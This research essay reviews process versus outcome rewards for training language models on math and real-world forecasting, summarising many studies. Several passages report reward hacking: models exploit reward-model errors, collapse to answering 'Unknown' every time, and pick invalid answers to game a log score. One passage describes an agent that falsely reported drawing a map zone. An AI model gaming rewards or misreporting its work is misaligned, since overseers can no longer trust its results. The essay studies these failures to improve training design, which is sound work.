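The policy gradient uses an outcome only to calculate a score. Outcome rewards are therefore more like the grades in Rose's experiment, or the points in the experiments by Hogarth and colleagues, than like ordinary outcome feedback.

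Hogarth's participants couldn't tell from a score which way to adjust, partly because they could try only one number per trial. When an algorithm scores forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 against the same outcome, the differences in score also show which way to adjust. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each forecast's score to get its advantage, so a harsh scale can't make every answer look like a failure. But the model learns only from differences between the answers it happens to write. If all four forecasts are 0.7, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome.

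AI training has a counterpart to the "probability feedback" that Tape and colleagues gave medical students. If developers knew the true probability p of an event, they could reward a forecast q with −(q − p)². When p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 would then beat 0.9 by 0.04 on every event, which is the same average lead as before but no longer depends on chance. Bereket and Leskovec discuss training models on estimated probabilities, but point out that reliable estimates may not exist.

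Process rewards are harder to match to a kind of feedback studied in people. Suppose a model doing Rose's stock market task writes that it will average the three brokers' forecasts, and that step gets a score of 0.2. The model would learn from task information that Broker 2 makes the smallest errors, but with only the score, it has to find better weights by trying others and getting higher scores. A teacher who puts ticks and crosses beside a student's working gives feedback much like a process reward. Cognitive information also differs from process rewards, because it doesn't evaluate the learner's weights.

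A process reward can still teach a model about the cues if whoever labels the steps understands them. A labeler can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but to check a step such as "the government has a large majority, so the bill has a 90% chance of passing", the labeler has to know how often such bills pass, which is task information. Labelers who are wrong about this will reward the wrong steps, and the model will learn their mistakes.

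## Process against outcome rewards on problems with checkable answers

Adelman found that information about the cues helped people even when the outcomes did not depend on luck. Mathematics problems allow a similar test with AI models because a program can check the final answer. This makes the outcome reward reliable, so researchers can see whether scores for individual steps add anything.

The rewards in these tasks are still noisy, but the noise comes from variation in the model's reasoning rather than from chance events in the world. On the same problem, a model can recover from a poor start in one attempt and spoil a good one in another. Suppose one first step leads to the right answer 60% of the time and another leads to it 50% of the time. After 196 attempts from each, the expected difference in success rates is twice its standard error. All of those attempts can be at a single problem,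 whereas reducing the noise in rewards for forecasts requires more events.

### The first two comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compares the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It reports final-answer error, the share of problems a model gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of its correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

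Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers led to about the same final-answer error as feedback on steps, with far fewer labels. To get a low reasoning error, they needed step labels or a learned grader that approximated those labels. Their best results were a final-answer error of 12.7%, down from the previous best of 16.8%, and a reasoning error of 3.4%, down from 14.0%. When reasoning error is 14%, rewarding correct answers reinforces about one flawed solution for every six sound ones. They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

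Six months later, Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that step labels were clearly better for getting right answers too. They trained one grader on step labels and another on final answers, but didn't use either signal to train the model that solved the problems. That model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem from MATH, a set of competition questions, and each grader picked one. The grader trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8%, which is the relative difference.

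Those two graders had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which all the graders learned from the same solutions. A large process reward model, rather than people, labeled the solutions. One grader learned from the model's label for each step, a second from its label for each whole solution, and a third from whether the final answer was right. The grader trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, and the one trained on whole-solution labels beat the one trained on final answers.

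This comparison separates two advantages of step verdicts. Whole-solution verdicts worked better than final-answer checks because those checks approve faulty solutions that happen to end correctly. The same judge supplied the whole-solution and step verdicts, so the remaining advantage of step verdicts must come from learning where a solution went wrong.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Lightman's group used harder problems, a stronger model and many more step labels. Picking one solution out of 1,860 is also a harder test of a grader than supplying rewards for training, because the grader picks wrongly if even one wrong solution convinces it. In training, an occasional wrong reward averages out with many others.

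### DeepSeek-R1

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that outcome rewards could greatly improve a model's performance in mathematics. While developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a large pre-trained model. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct final answers or code that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not score the individual steps. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, accuracy rose from about 16% to over 70%. The solutions also grew longer, and the model began to go back and correct its earlier steps.

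DeepSeek's researchers had also tried process reward models, and they gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates training. They still considered process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman's group had used them.

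DeepSeek published no scores for a matching run with process rewards, so R1 shows that outcome rewards can be enough for a strong model, but not that they are better than process rewards. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages, which also fits Uesato's finding about reasoning quality. DeepSeek used example solutions and further training to fix these problems in R1.

### Are outcomes harder to learn from?

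Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions one score for a long solution contains only modestly less information than a score for every step. They used least squares, which can also recover cue weights from outcomes. Here the steps correspond to the cues and the total score to the criterion.

1. Collect N solutions of H steps each, knowing only the total score R of each solution.
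2. Write s_h for the situation before step h and a_h for the step taken. Find the scoring function r̂ that minimizes the sum over all solutions of (r̂(s_1, a_1) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)².
3. Use r̂ as the process reward in any learning algorithm that needs one.

If a model then behaves differently from the one that wrote the solutions, the error in its estimated average score is at most of the order of

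H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

where M is the number of candidate scoring functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the new behavior. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the old one did.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with two equally likely options, and the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. Any particular complete solution appears about once in a million attempts, but any particular choice at a single step appears in half of them. For a new model that always takes the same path, C is 2, whereas the same ratio for complete solutions is about a million.

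Language models don't fit this example. The situation before each token includes all the earlier text, so covering the last step means covering the whole solution, as Jia and colleagues note when discussing a related algorithm. C is then enormous for process rewards as well. The theorem still gives process rewards no great advantage, but it guarantees little for either signal. Under the bound, the required data can also grow with the cube of the number of steps, so a task twice as long could need eight times as many solutions.

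The theorem also requires the true step scores to add up to the outcome, and this assumption matters more for the comparison with human labels. Labels for correct reasoning don't have to add up this way. For example, a solution with a wrong step and a right answer gets full marks for its outcome but not for its reasoning. Such labels contain information that no number of final answers can supply, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

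Some automatic labels score a step by how often a model goes on to reach the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that using these scores as rewards can lead to a worse model, while using the *change* in the chance of success is safe if the estimates are accurate. A made-up example with three steps and a starting chance of 0.3 shows the problem.

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum | Change at each step | Sum |
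| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends correctly | 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 1.7 | 0, +0.1, +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Ends wrongly | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | +0.6, 0, −0.9 | −0.3 |

If a solution's reward is the sum of its estimated chances of success after each step, a wrong solution that looked promising until the last step can score higher than a right one. Rewarding the change in that chance at each step avoids this, because the changes add up to the final result minus the starting chance. A right answer therefore scores higher than a wrong answer to the same problem.

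### When the model rarely succeeds

An outcome reward teaches a model nothing if all its answers to a problem are wrong. If it solves the problem with probability p and writes G answers, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance that five answers include both right and wrong ones is 94%. It falls to 41% if the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem, and to 5% if it has a 1% chance. When all five answers are wrong, step scores can still separate the better ones from the worse ones. But generating 64 answers instead of five raises the 5% to 47%, so developers with strong models and large budgets need step scores less.

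This may be why process rewards did so well in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, which used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters. The model wrote five answers to each GSM8K problem during training.

| Weight on the process reward | Correct answers on 1,319 test problems |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 49.30% |
| 0% (outcome only) | 53.75% |

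The untrained model scored 33.13%, but it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so that figure is a poor baseline. The ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is about five times the standard error due to the choice of test problems, but a second training run might still give a different gap. The low score at 10% could mean that the two signals conflict, as the paper suggests, or that runs vary by several points. The process reward also contained much of the outcome reward, because the last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer.

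Process rewards alone did not make the reasoning sounder. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the model with a 90% process weight. These figures contradict the abstract's claim that process-only training produced more valid steps. The process-only model wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation.

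Developers can also use a weak model's mistakes to choose its training examples. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger model to list the skills missing from a student model's poor solutions, then trained the student on worked examples that required those skills. Accuracy on MATH rose from 44.0% to 51.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 45.4% after training with outcome rewards. Training on examples chosen only for their resemblance to the difficult problems raised accuracy to just 46.0%, so identifying the missing skills seems to have helped.

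A Qwen model of similar size, which started at 55.8%, showed the reverse order, reaching 61.6% with outcome rewards and 58.4% with the targeted examples. Both models did best with the targeted examples followed by outcome rewards. The reversal is what one would expect if outcome rewards need a model that already succeeds fairly often, but two models are too few to show that the stronger start caused it.

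### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Outcome rewards also reinforce bad reasoning when it reaches the right answer. How often this happens depends partly on the form of the answer. A guess is almost never right on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but it is right half the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions.

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on puzzles about restaurant prices that required chains of 5 to 14 equations. Half the puzzles lacked a necessary equation, so the correct answer to those was "Unknown". With outcome rewards, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" every time and scored exactly 50%. Before training, they had solved fewer than 1% of the solvable puzzles, so trying to solve a puzzle earned almost no reward, while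 answering "Unknown" earned the full reward half the time.

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder problem in a controlled experiment. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial stories about people who sell, lend and break objects. The model answered deductive questions, such as who had an object at the end, and abductive questions, which required it to infer a missing event or initial fact.

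A response earned nothing unless its answer was correct. For correct answers, a share of the reward depended on whether the reasoning matched the full correct solution, and the researchers varied this share from 0% to 100%. At 0%, a pure outcome reward, training made the model worse at abductive questions. A share of 20% was enough to reverse this decline. Performance on deductive questions improved most at 80%.

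On GSM8K, the process score gave wrong answers partial credit. Here they earned nothing, so it could help only by favoring correct answers with sound reasoning over correct answers with unsound reasoning. Zhu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer matched, so the outcome reward may have damaged the model's reasoning without making its answers less accurate. They also trained only one model for each setting.

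### Whether anyone can score the steps

Process rewards can help only if the step scores are good. Liu and colleagues tried many designs on their price puzzles and on a set of logic puzzles. They split solutions into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers, and scored the steps with another language model, rules that matched intermediate values, or measures of the model's own uncertainty. No design gave a useful signal for any of the three models.

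This is evidence against a general recipe for process rewards, but Liu's group reported no scores, so we can't tell how badly each design failed. Unclear steps can't fully explain the failures, because a program could check the intermediate prices exactly. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of answers did help, raising accuracy on the price puzzles to between 61% and 99%. A worked solution shows a model steps it would never have written itself, which a score can't do because it can only favor steps the model already writes.

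In data analysis, code can run without an error message and still be wrong. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map. The program ran and saved the image without the zone, but a process reward model marked the step correct. Existing graders also penalized useful mistakes, such as guessing a column name and learning from the error message that it didn't exist.

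Qiu and colleagues used existing process reward models to choose among 16 analyses for each task in a benchmark called DABStep. The best of these models reached 34% accuracy, while taking the most common answer gave 38%. The researchers then built their own model, which could run code to check a step and gave half marks for correctable mistakes, and it reached 41%. A large language model produced its training labels, which agreed with human experts in 86 of 100 spot checks.

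They also used the new grader to train a 7-billion-parameter agent, with half the reward based on the outcome and half on the average step score. The agent scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks, beating the same model trained on outcomes alone. Its average reward kept rising with the mixed reward, but with outcome rewards alone it stopped rising after about 200 training steps and the agent's answers became less varied. Some of the benefit may have come from the judgment of the much larger model that labeled the grader's training data, rather than from scoring steps.

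Process rewards have more to add in long tasks, where the final result reveals less about any single action, but the value of each action is also harder to judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that graders for agents often have to estimate this value from eventual outcomes, which brings back the problem that step scores were supposed to solve. It proposes using a program to check each step against a formal specification instead. This requires neither step labels nor a learned grader's judgment, but checking the type of a step's output can't show that the step was sensible.

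## Training models to forecast real events from outcomes

A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known. Researchers have therefore trained language models on thousands of questions about real events, scoring each forecast against what happened.

### Learning from 5,120 news events

Turtel and colleagues had to keep the answers to their training questions out of the news that their *Future-as-Label* model read. They did this in four steps:

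1. They froze a collection of English-language news at a date between July 2024 and January 2025, leaving out articles without a clear publication time.
2. Using only that news, they generated a yes-or-no question about something that might happen in the following days or weeks.
3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later sources and recorded the outcome without seeing any forecasts. The researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence.
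4. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, read only the earlier news.

Every outcome came after Qwen3-32B's original training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized it. Forecasting training made a single pass through its own dataset.

The researchers tested the model on 500 more generated questions and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. They reported the expected calibration error as well as the Brier score. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted forecasts into ten groups by stated probability, measured the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaged the gaps.

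| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

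The trained model did better than a model seven times its size. The improvement is large, but the starting point was poor, since answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

The model's remaining miscalibration is smaller than the measured error suggests, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show some error. The events in a small group rarely happen at exactly the expected rate. With ten equal groups and the same Brier scores, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.06 on the Metaculus questions and 0.05 on the generated ones. The model's error on the generated questions was therefore about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show on a test of that size.

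The researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Lightning Rod Labs (2026), which offers forecasting models trained for customers' fields. But they released the training data and the model, so others can check the work.

### Where the improvement comes from

An earlier paper from the same company, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 of these questions and about 100,000 generated ones, giving it news headlines from before each forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training. Market prices scored 0.151, so the gap between the model and the market shrank by about two fifths. Some of that gain may have come from taking the median of seven forecasts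 rather than from training.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, describes how Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. It uses a rescaled log score that gives 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. On Metaculus questions from spring 2025, training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened therefore rose from about 65% to 69%.

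Someone who answered 18.8% to all of those questions would have scored 22.3. That score implies that about 23% of the events happened and that the same answer would have had a Brier score of about 0.18. The trained model in *Future-as-Label* did no better than that. The two Brier scores aren't directly comparable, because Turtel and colleagues used other Metaculus questions and don't report how many of the events happened. But a model can score much better than 0.25 just by learning that most events people ask about don't happen. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that training on outcomes alone may encourage this kind of forecasting.

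Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence on what the training teaches. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a dated news archive before forecasting. Many of their questions had more than two possible answers, so they scored each forecast by adding up the squared errors over all the answers. Spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771. Training lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of questions on which its top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5%.

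To separate better searching from better judgment, the researchers gave the articles each version had found to both versions of the model. They also tested both with no articles.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| After training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

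Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. More than half of that 0.06 also appeared when the models had no articles. There, the untrained model did worse than a forecast that assigns equal probabilities to every outcome, and the trained model did about as well as that forecast. So the model partly learned to stop making confident guesses. The rest of the gain suggests that it also got better at weighing evidence.

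A model can also become better calibrated and still forecast poorly. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 2,113 Polymarket questions, letting it search the web but hiding the market price. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions, its Brier score was 0.254, which the paper presents as better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other leading models. With so few questions, a difference of 0.002 is far too small to show that one model is better, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, beating all five. The market scored 0.189. The questions were hard by design, because the researchers kept only those with market prices between 10% and 90%.

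### Rewards that damage calibration

Experiments confirm that rescaling the scores within each group pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Bereket and Leskovec compared training with and without this rescaling, first in a simulation with known probabilities and then on laboratory data. In the laboratory task, a language model predicted whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a particular feature of a cell. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* made the same comparison on Polymarket questions.

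| Experiment | Measure | With rescaling | Without rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Expected calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Gene experiments | Expected calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Polymarket questions | Forecasts in the lowest or highest 10% of the scale | 39.3% | 7.9% |

The problem didn't show up in accuracy. In the simulation, both methods put 75% of events on the correct side of 50%, and in the gene experiments the two methods got 67% and 68% right. Ye and colleagues also found that rescaling gradually worsened the probabilities, whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score, while the model's top choice was right about as often as before. Developers who check only whether a model picks the right answer could easily miss that its probabilities have become worse.

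Ranking forecasts should have a similar effect. Lightning Rod Labs' web page for *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a method in which a model makes two forecasts for each question and is trained to prefer the one closer to the outcome. Like rescaling, this method ignores how badly the losing forecast missed, so training gives the model no incentive to be cautious.

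Training on the same questions repeatedly can also produce extreme forecasts. A question's outcome never changes, so a model that recognizes the question can do best by answering 0% or 100%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports severe overfitting from repeated passes and uses each question only once. But repetition isn't always harmful. Bereket and Leskovec's model went through the gene data 16 times and was still well calibrated on new genes when they left out the rescaling.

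Rewarding a model only for being right doesn't train it to state its confidence accurately. Suppose a model predicts the winner of an election and says how sure it is. If the reward is 1 for the right name and 0 for the wrong one, the model gets the same reward whether it says 60% or 99%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to fix this. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

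R = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average reward is highest when it states q = p. That average is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The log score doesn't work here, although it also rewards honest probabilities. A model that states q = p gets an average reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative unless p is above about 0.65. A model less sure than that can get a higher reward, exactly 0, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a simple task where one possible answer was always invalid. With the log term, the model chose the invalid answer almost every time, which gave it nearly perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier term,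 it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02.

Turtel and colleagues could use the log score safely because their model only gave the probability of a stated event, so it couldn't switch to an easier one. Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier score, even for such questions. This may be because the Brier score limits the penalty for any one forecast, while the log score does not.

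### Leaks from the future

A test on past events is only fair if the model has no access to the outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that some early claims of near-expert forecasting relied on events already covered in the models' training data, or on searches that returned articles published after the event.

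Some leaks are harder to see because they come from how questions are selected. Suppose researchers collect settled questions in June, including "Will the minister resign by December?" The minister must have resigned, because a "no" can't be final until December. Every question of this kind that settles early will have the answer "yes". *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* avoids this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. It also places every test forecast after the last training outcome and uses another model to find news stories with information from after the forecast date.

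Mantic's training and test periods overlapped. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so news in the later training prompts may have included the answers to some test questions. *Future-as-Label* has a much smaller overlap. Its training forecasts ended in January 2025, but some of the events they predicted were settled weeks later, after the first test forecasts.

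Strict filters can also leave a model with outdated information. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and had a language model check what was left. In one of their example runs, the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, so the model relied on an article from August 2024 and reasoned as if that year's election hadn't happened yet.

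The safest method is to train on questions whose answers are not yet known. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a system called FutureWorld does this, rewarding forecasts only after the events. The drawback is that every reward is delayed.

### Shared luck and wrong answers

A model can learn much less from repeated questions about the same event than from the same number of questions about different events. Ye and colleagues trained on 3,965 forecasts of only 1,028 events, each forecast on about four dates. If an unlikely event happened, every forecast for it pushed the model in the same direction. The extra dates still improved the score from 0.668 with one date per event to 0.626 with the full set (lower is better), and they helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Seeing the same event with different amounts of news seems to be useful practice,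 even though it provides no new outcomes.

Different events can share luck as well. About a third of the training questions in *Do Your Own Research*, or roughly 718, concern cryptocurrency and finance, and one market crash could settle many of them. If the outcomes of n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

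independent questions. With n = 718 and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20. The real figure is probably higher, because a crash makes some events more likely and others less so. But a model that trains on a few months of financial questions may learn the mood of those months. Lee and colleagues give the similar example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and then fails in a downturn.

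Training on more past events would help, but the model's pretraining data may already include their outcomes. An older model's pretraining data ends earlier, which leaves more events to use, but the model reasons less well and its background knowledge is more out of date.

Mistakes in recording outcomes also affect what a model learns. Turtel and colleagues describe errors by the model that settled their questions as a source of noise. But even purely random errors would bias the forecasts. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, an event with a 2% chance will appear to have happened

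0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 6.8%

of the time. The reward would then teach the model to say 6.8%. A test with the same kind of errors would not expose the problem, which is one reason to test on questions from somewhere else, as Turtel and colleagues did with Metaculus.

The quality of the questions can matter more than their number. *Curating the Future* generated open-ended questions from daily news and found that training a model on them directly made it worse. The model improved only when trained on carefully selected questions.

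### AI and human forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as expert human forecasters on several public tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places on August 20 in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. They finished first and second in September. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported in October that no AI had won the contest before.

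Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring and about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could be ahead by as much as 6. Individually, four professionals still ranked above every bot.

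We can't tell from these results how much training on outcomes contributes. Mantic says the most successful tournament systems have combined general models with evidence-gathering tools, and that to its knowledge nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Its own system beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup without such training. After surveying 39 bot developers that season, Metaculus concluded that when everyone uses leading models, the software around the model makes a much larger difference. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to enter the same system with and without it.

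### Outcome against process rewards in forecasting

Afifi's model gave the meeting a 20% chance, but its reasoning about Iran treated the 2024 election as still to come. The meeting didn't happen, so in training the forecast would have received a reward of 0.96 out of 1, and the algorithm could have reinforced the outdated reasoning along with the forecast.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined the reasoning behind 150 forecasts by leading AI systems. The systems picked the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal faulty reasoning, but the forecasts covered only 30 questions. Over thousands of questions, bad reasoning should lead to worse scores, unless it doesn't affect the forecasts.

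Chai and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters, rewarding it only for its research and reasoning, as scored by a language model. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, the Brier score fell from 0.192 to 0.151 with one training algorithm and to 0.176 with another. This shows that a process reward can improve forecasts even when outcomes play no part in it. The researchers didn't train a matching model on outcomes, so the study doesn't show that process rewards work better than outcome rewards.

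No published experiment appears to have made that comparison on forecasting questions. Comparing Chai's result with results from outcome training can't answer the question either, because the models, questions and search tools all differed. Some of the training described as outcome-based also scored the model's text. In its larger runs, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* subtracted points for gibberish and could add points for a good explanation, because a reward based only on the final probability had let the text become partly unreadable.

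## Training signals that say which evidence matters

A score for good reasoning doesn't by itself show a model which evidence it should have relied on. Four other kinds of training signal come closer. The table shows what each might look like on day 42 of Rose's stock market task, when the brokers forecast −11.3, +1.9 and +5.4.

| Signal | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Feature feedback | "The market rose today, unlike on the day you compared it with, because Broker 2 forecast a rise." |
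| Probability target | "The chance of a rise was 62%." |
| Written critique | "You relied too much on Broker 1, who makes the largest errors." |
| Rubric score | "0.4 out of 1 for weighing sources by their reliability." |

The critique most resembles the task information that helped people, because it specifies how far to trust a particular cue. The probability reflects all three cues at once, so a model has to compare many days to learn what each broker contributes.

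### Marking the relevant feature

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) analyses a teacher who corrects each mistake and explains it. Suppose a program classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water.

The program keeps a list of rules, each consisting of a label and the conditions for applying it. After each mistake, it adds one condition, either to an existing rule or as the start of a new one. If the teacher thinks of the animals as m groups, such as land mammals and bony fish, the program never needs more than m rules with m conditions each. It therefore makes at most m² mistakes, however many features the animals have. In an illustrative run with 101 animals and 21 features, it made 14 mistakes and then no more.

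Correct labels alone can teach far less than labels combined with feedback about which feature matters. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example in which every case has infinitely many yes-or-no features and the label always equals the same one. If an opponent chooses the cases, a program that sees only labels can be wrong every time. A program that also gets feature feedback makes only one mistake, because the teacher then names the feature that determines the label.

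The advantage is much smaller when there are finitely many features and the program can keep track of them all. With a million features, it can go with the majority prediction of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes learning from labels alone.

These results assume a teacher who is always right, and errors are expensive. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allowed for exceptions, such as a platypus that doesn't fit the teacher's groups. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, then reduced the maximum number of mistakes with k exceptions to

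m(m − 1) + mk

With ten groups, that is 90 mistakes plus ten more for every exception. In ordinary learning, a wrong label causes only about one extra mistake. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that in some tasks a faulty explanation can cause nearly as many mistakes as learning the whole task again.

Exceptions are common in forecasting. If 1,000 events each have a 70% chance of going the way the best rule predicts, about 300 will go the other way. The formula then allows 3,090 mistakes, which is more than the number of events, so it guarantees nothing. Sabato's result for cases drawn at random is more useful. The program's error rate falls to the rate of exceptions, here 30%, and the number of cases it needs grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. No forecaster could do better at predicting which way events will go, but the program still wouldn't learn to state a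 probability.

The teacher must know which feature separates two cases, and there may be no such feature when an outcome was just bad luck. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the original paper, also worried that the method shifts all the work of building the model to the teacher. The same concern could apply to many experiments in which people received task information.

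### Probabilities as targets

A teacher who can't explain an event may still be able to estimate its probability. For an event with a 70% chance, the outcome is 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. As an estimate of 0.7 it is right on average, but its variance is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

When the correct value is 0.7, a target fixed at 0.7 has no variance and no error. A target fixed at 0.8 also has no variance, but a model that learns to match it will be 0.1 too high.

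Less noisy feedback also makes it easier to see how much a cue contributes. Suppose a lead in the polls raises a candidate's chance of winning from 60% to 70%. Accurate probabilities for two elections, identical except for the lead, would show the 10-point difference. A learner who saw only who won would need about 180 elections of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

A biased target probability can still be better than outcomes if similar events are rare. A target that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, while the average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n. The biased target therefore has the lower expected squared error only when there are fewer than 21 similar events.

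Lee and colleagues likewise recommend training on market prices for events with few close parallels, such as presidential elections, and on outcomes for events with many. They also point out that a model trained only on prices will have difficulty beating the market. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, prices can contain errors from thin trading and from traders copying one another. Errors that differ from market to market will partly cancel out in training, but the model will learn errors that the markets share.

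Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared the two kinds of target on the same number of examples. He used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of a small model was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. Another was rewarded for getting close to either 0 or 100, drawn at random, with the true answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, the first version gave the exact answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third version, rewarded only for using the right format, reached about 67.5%.

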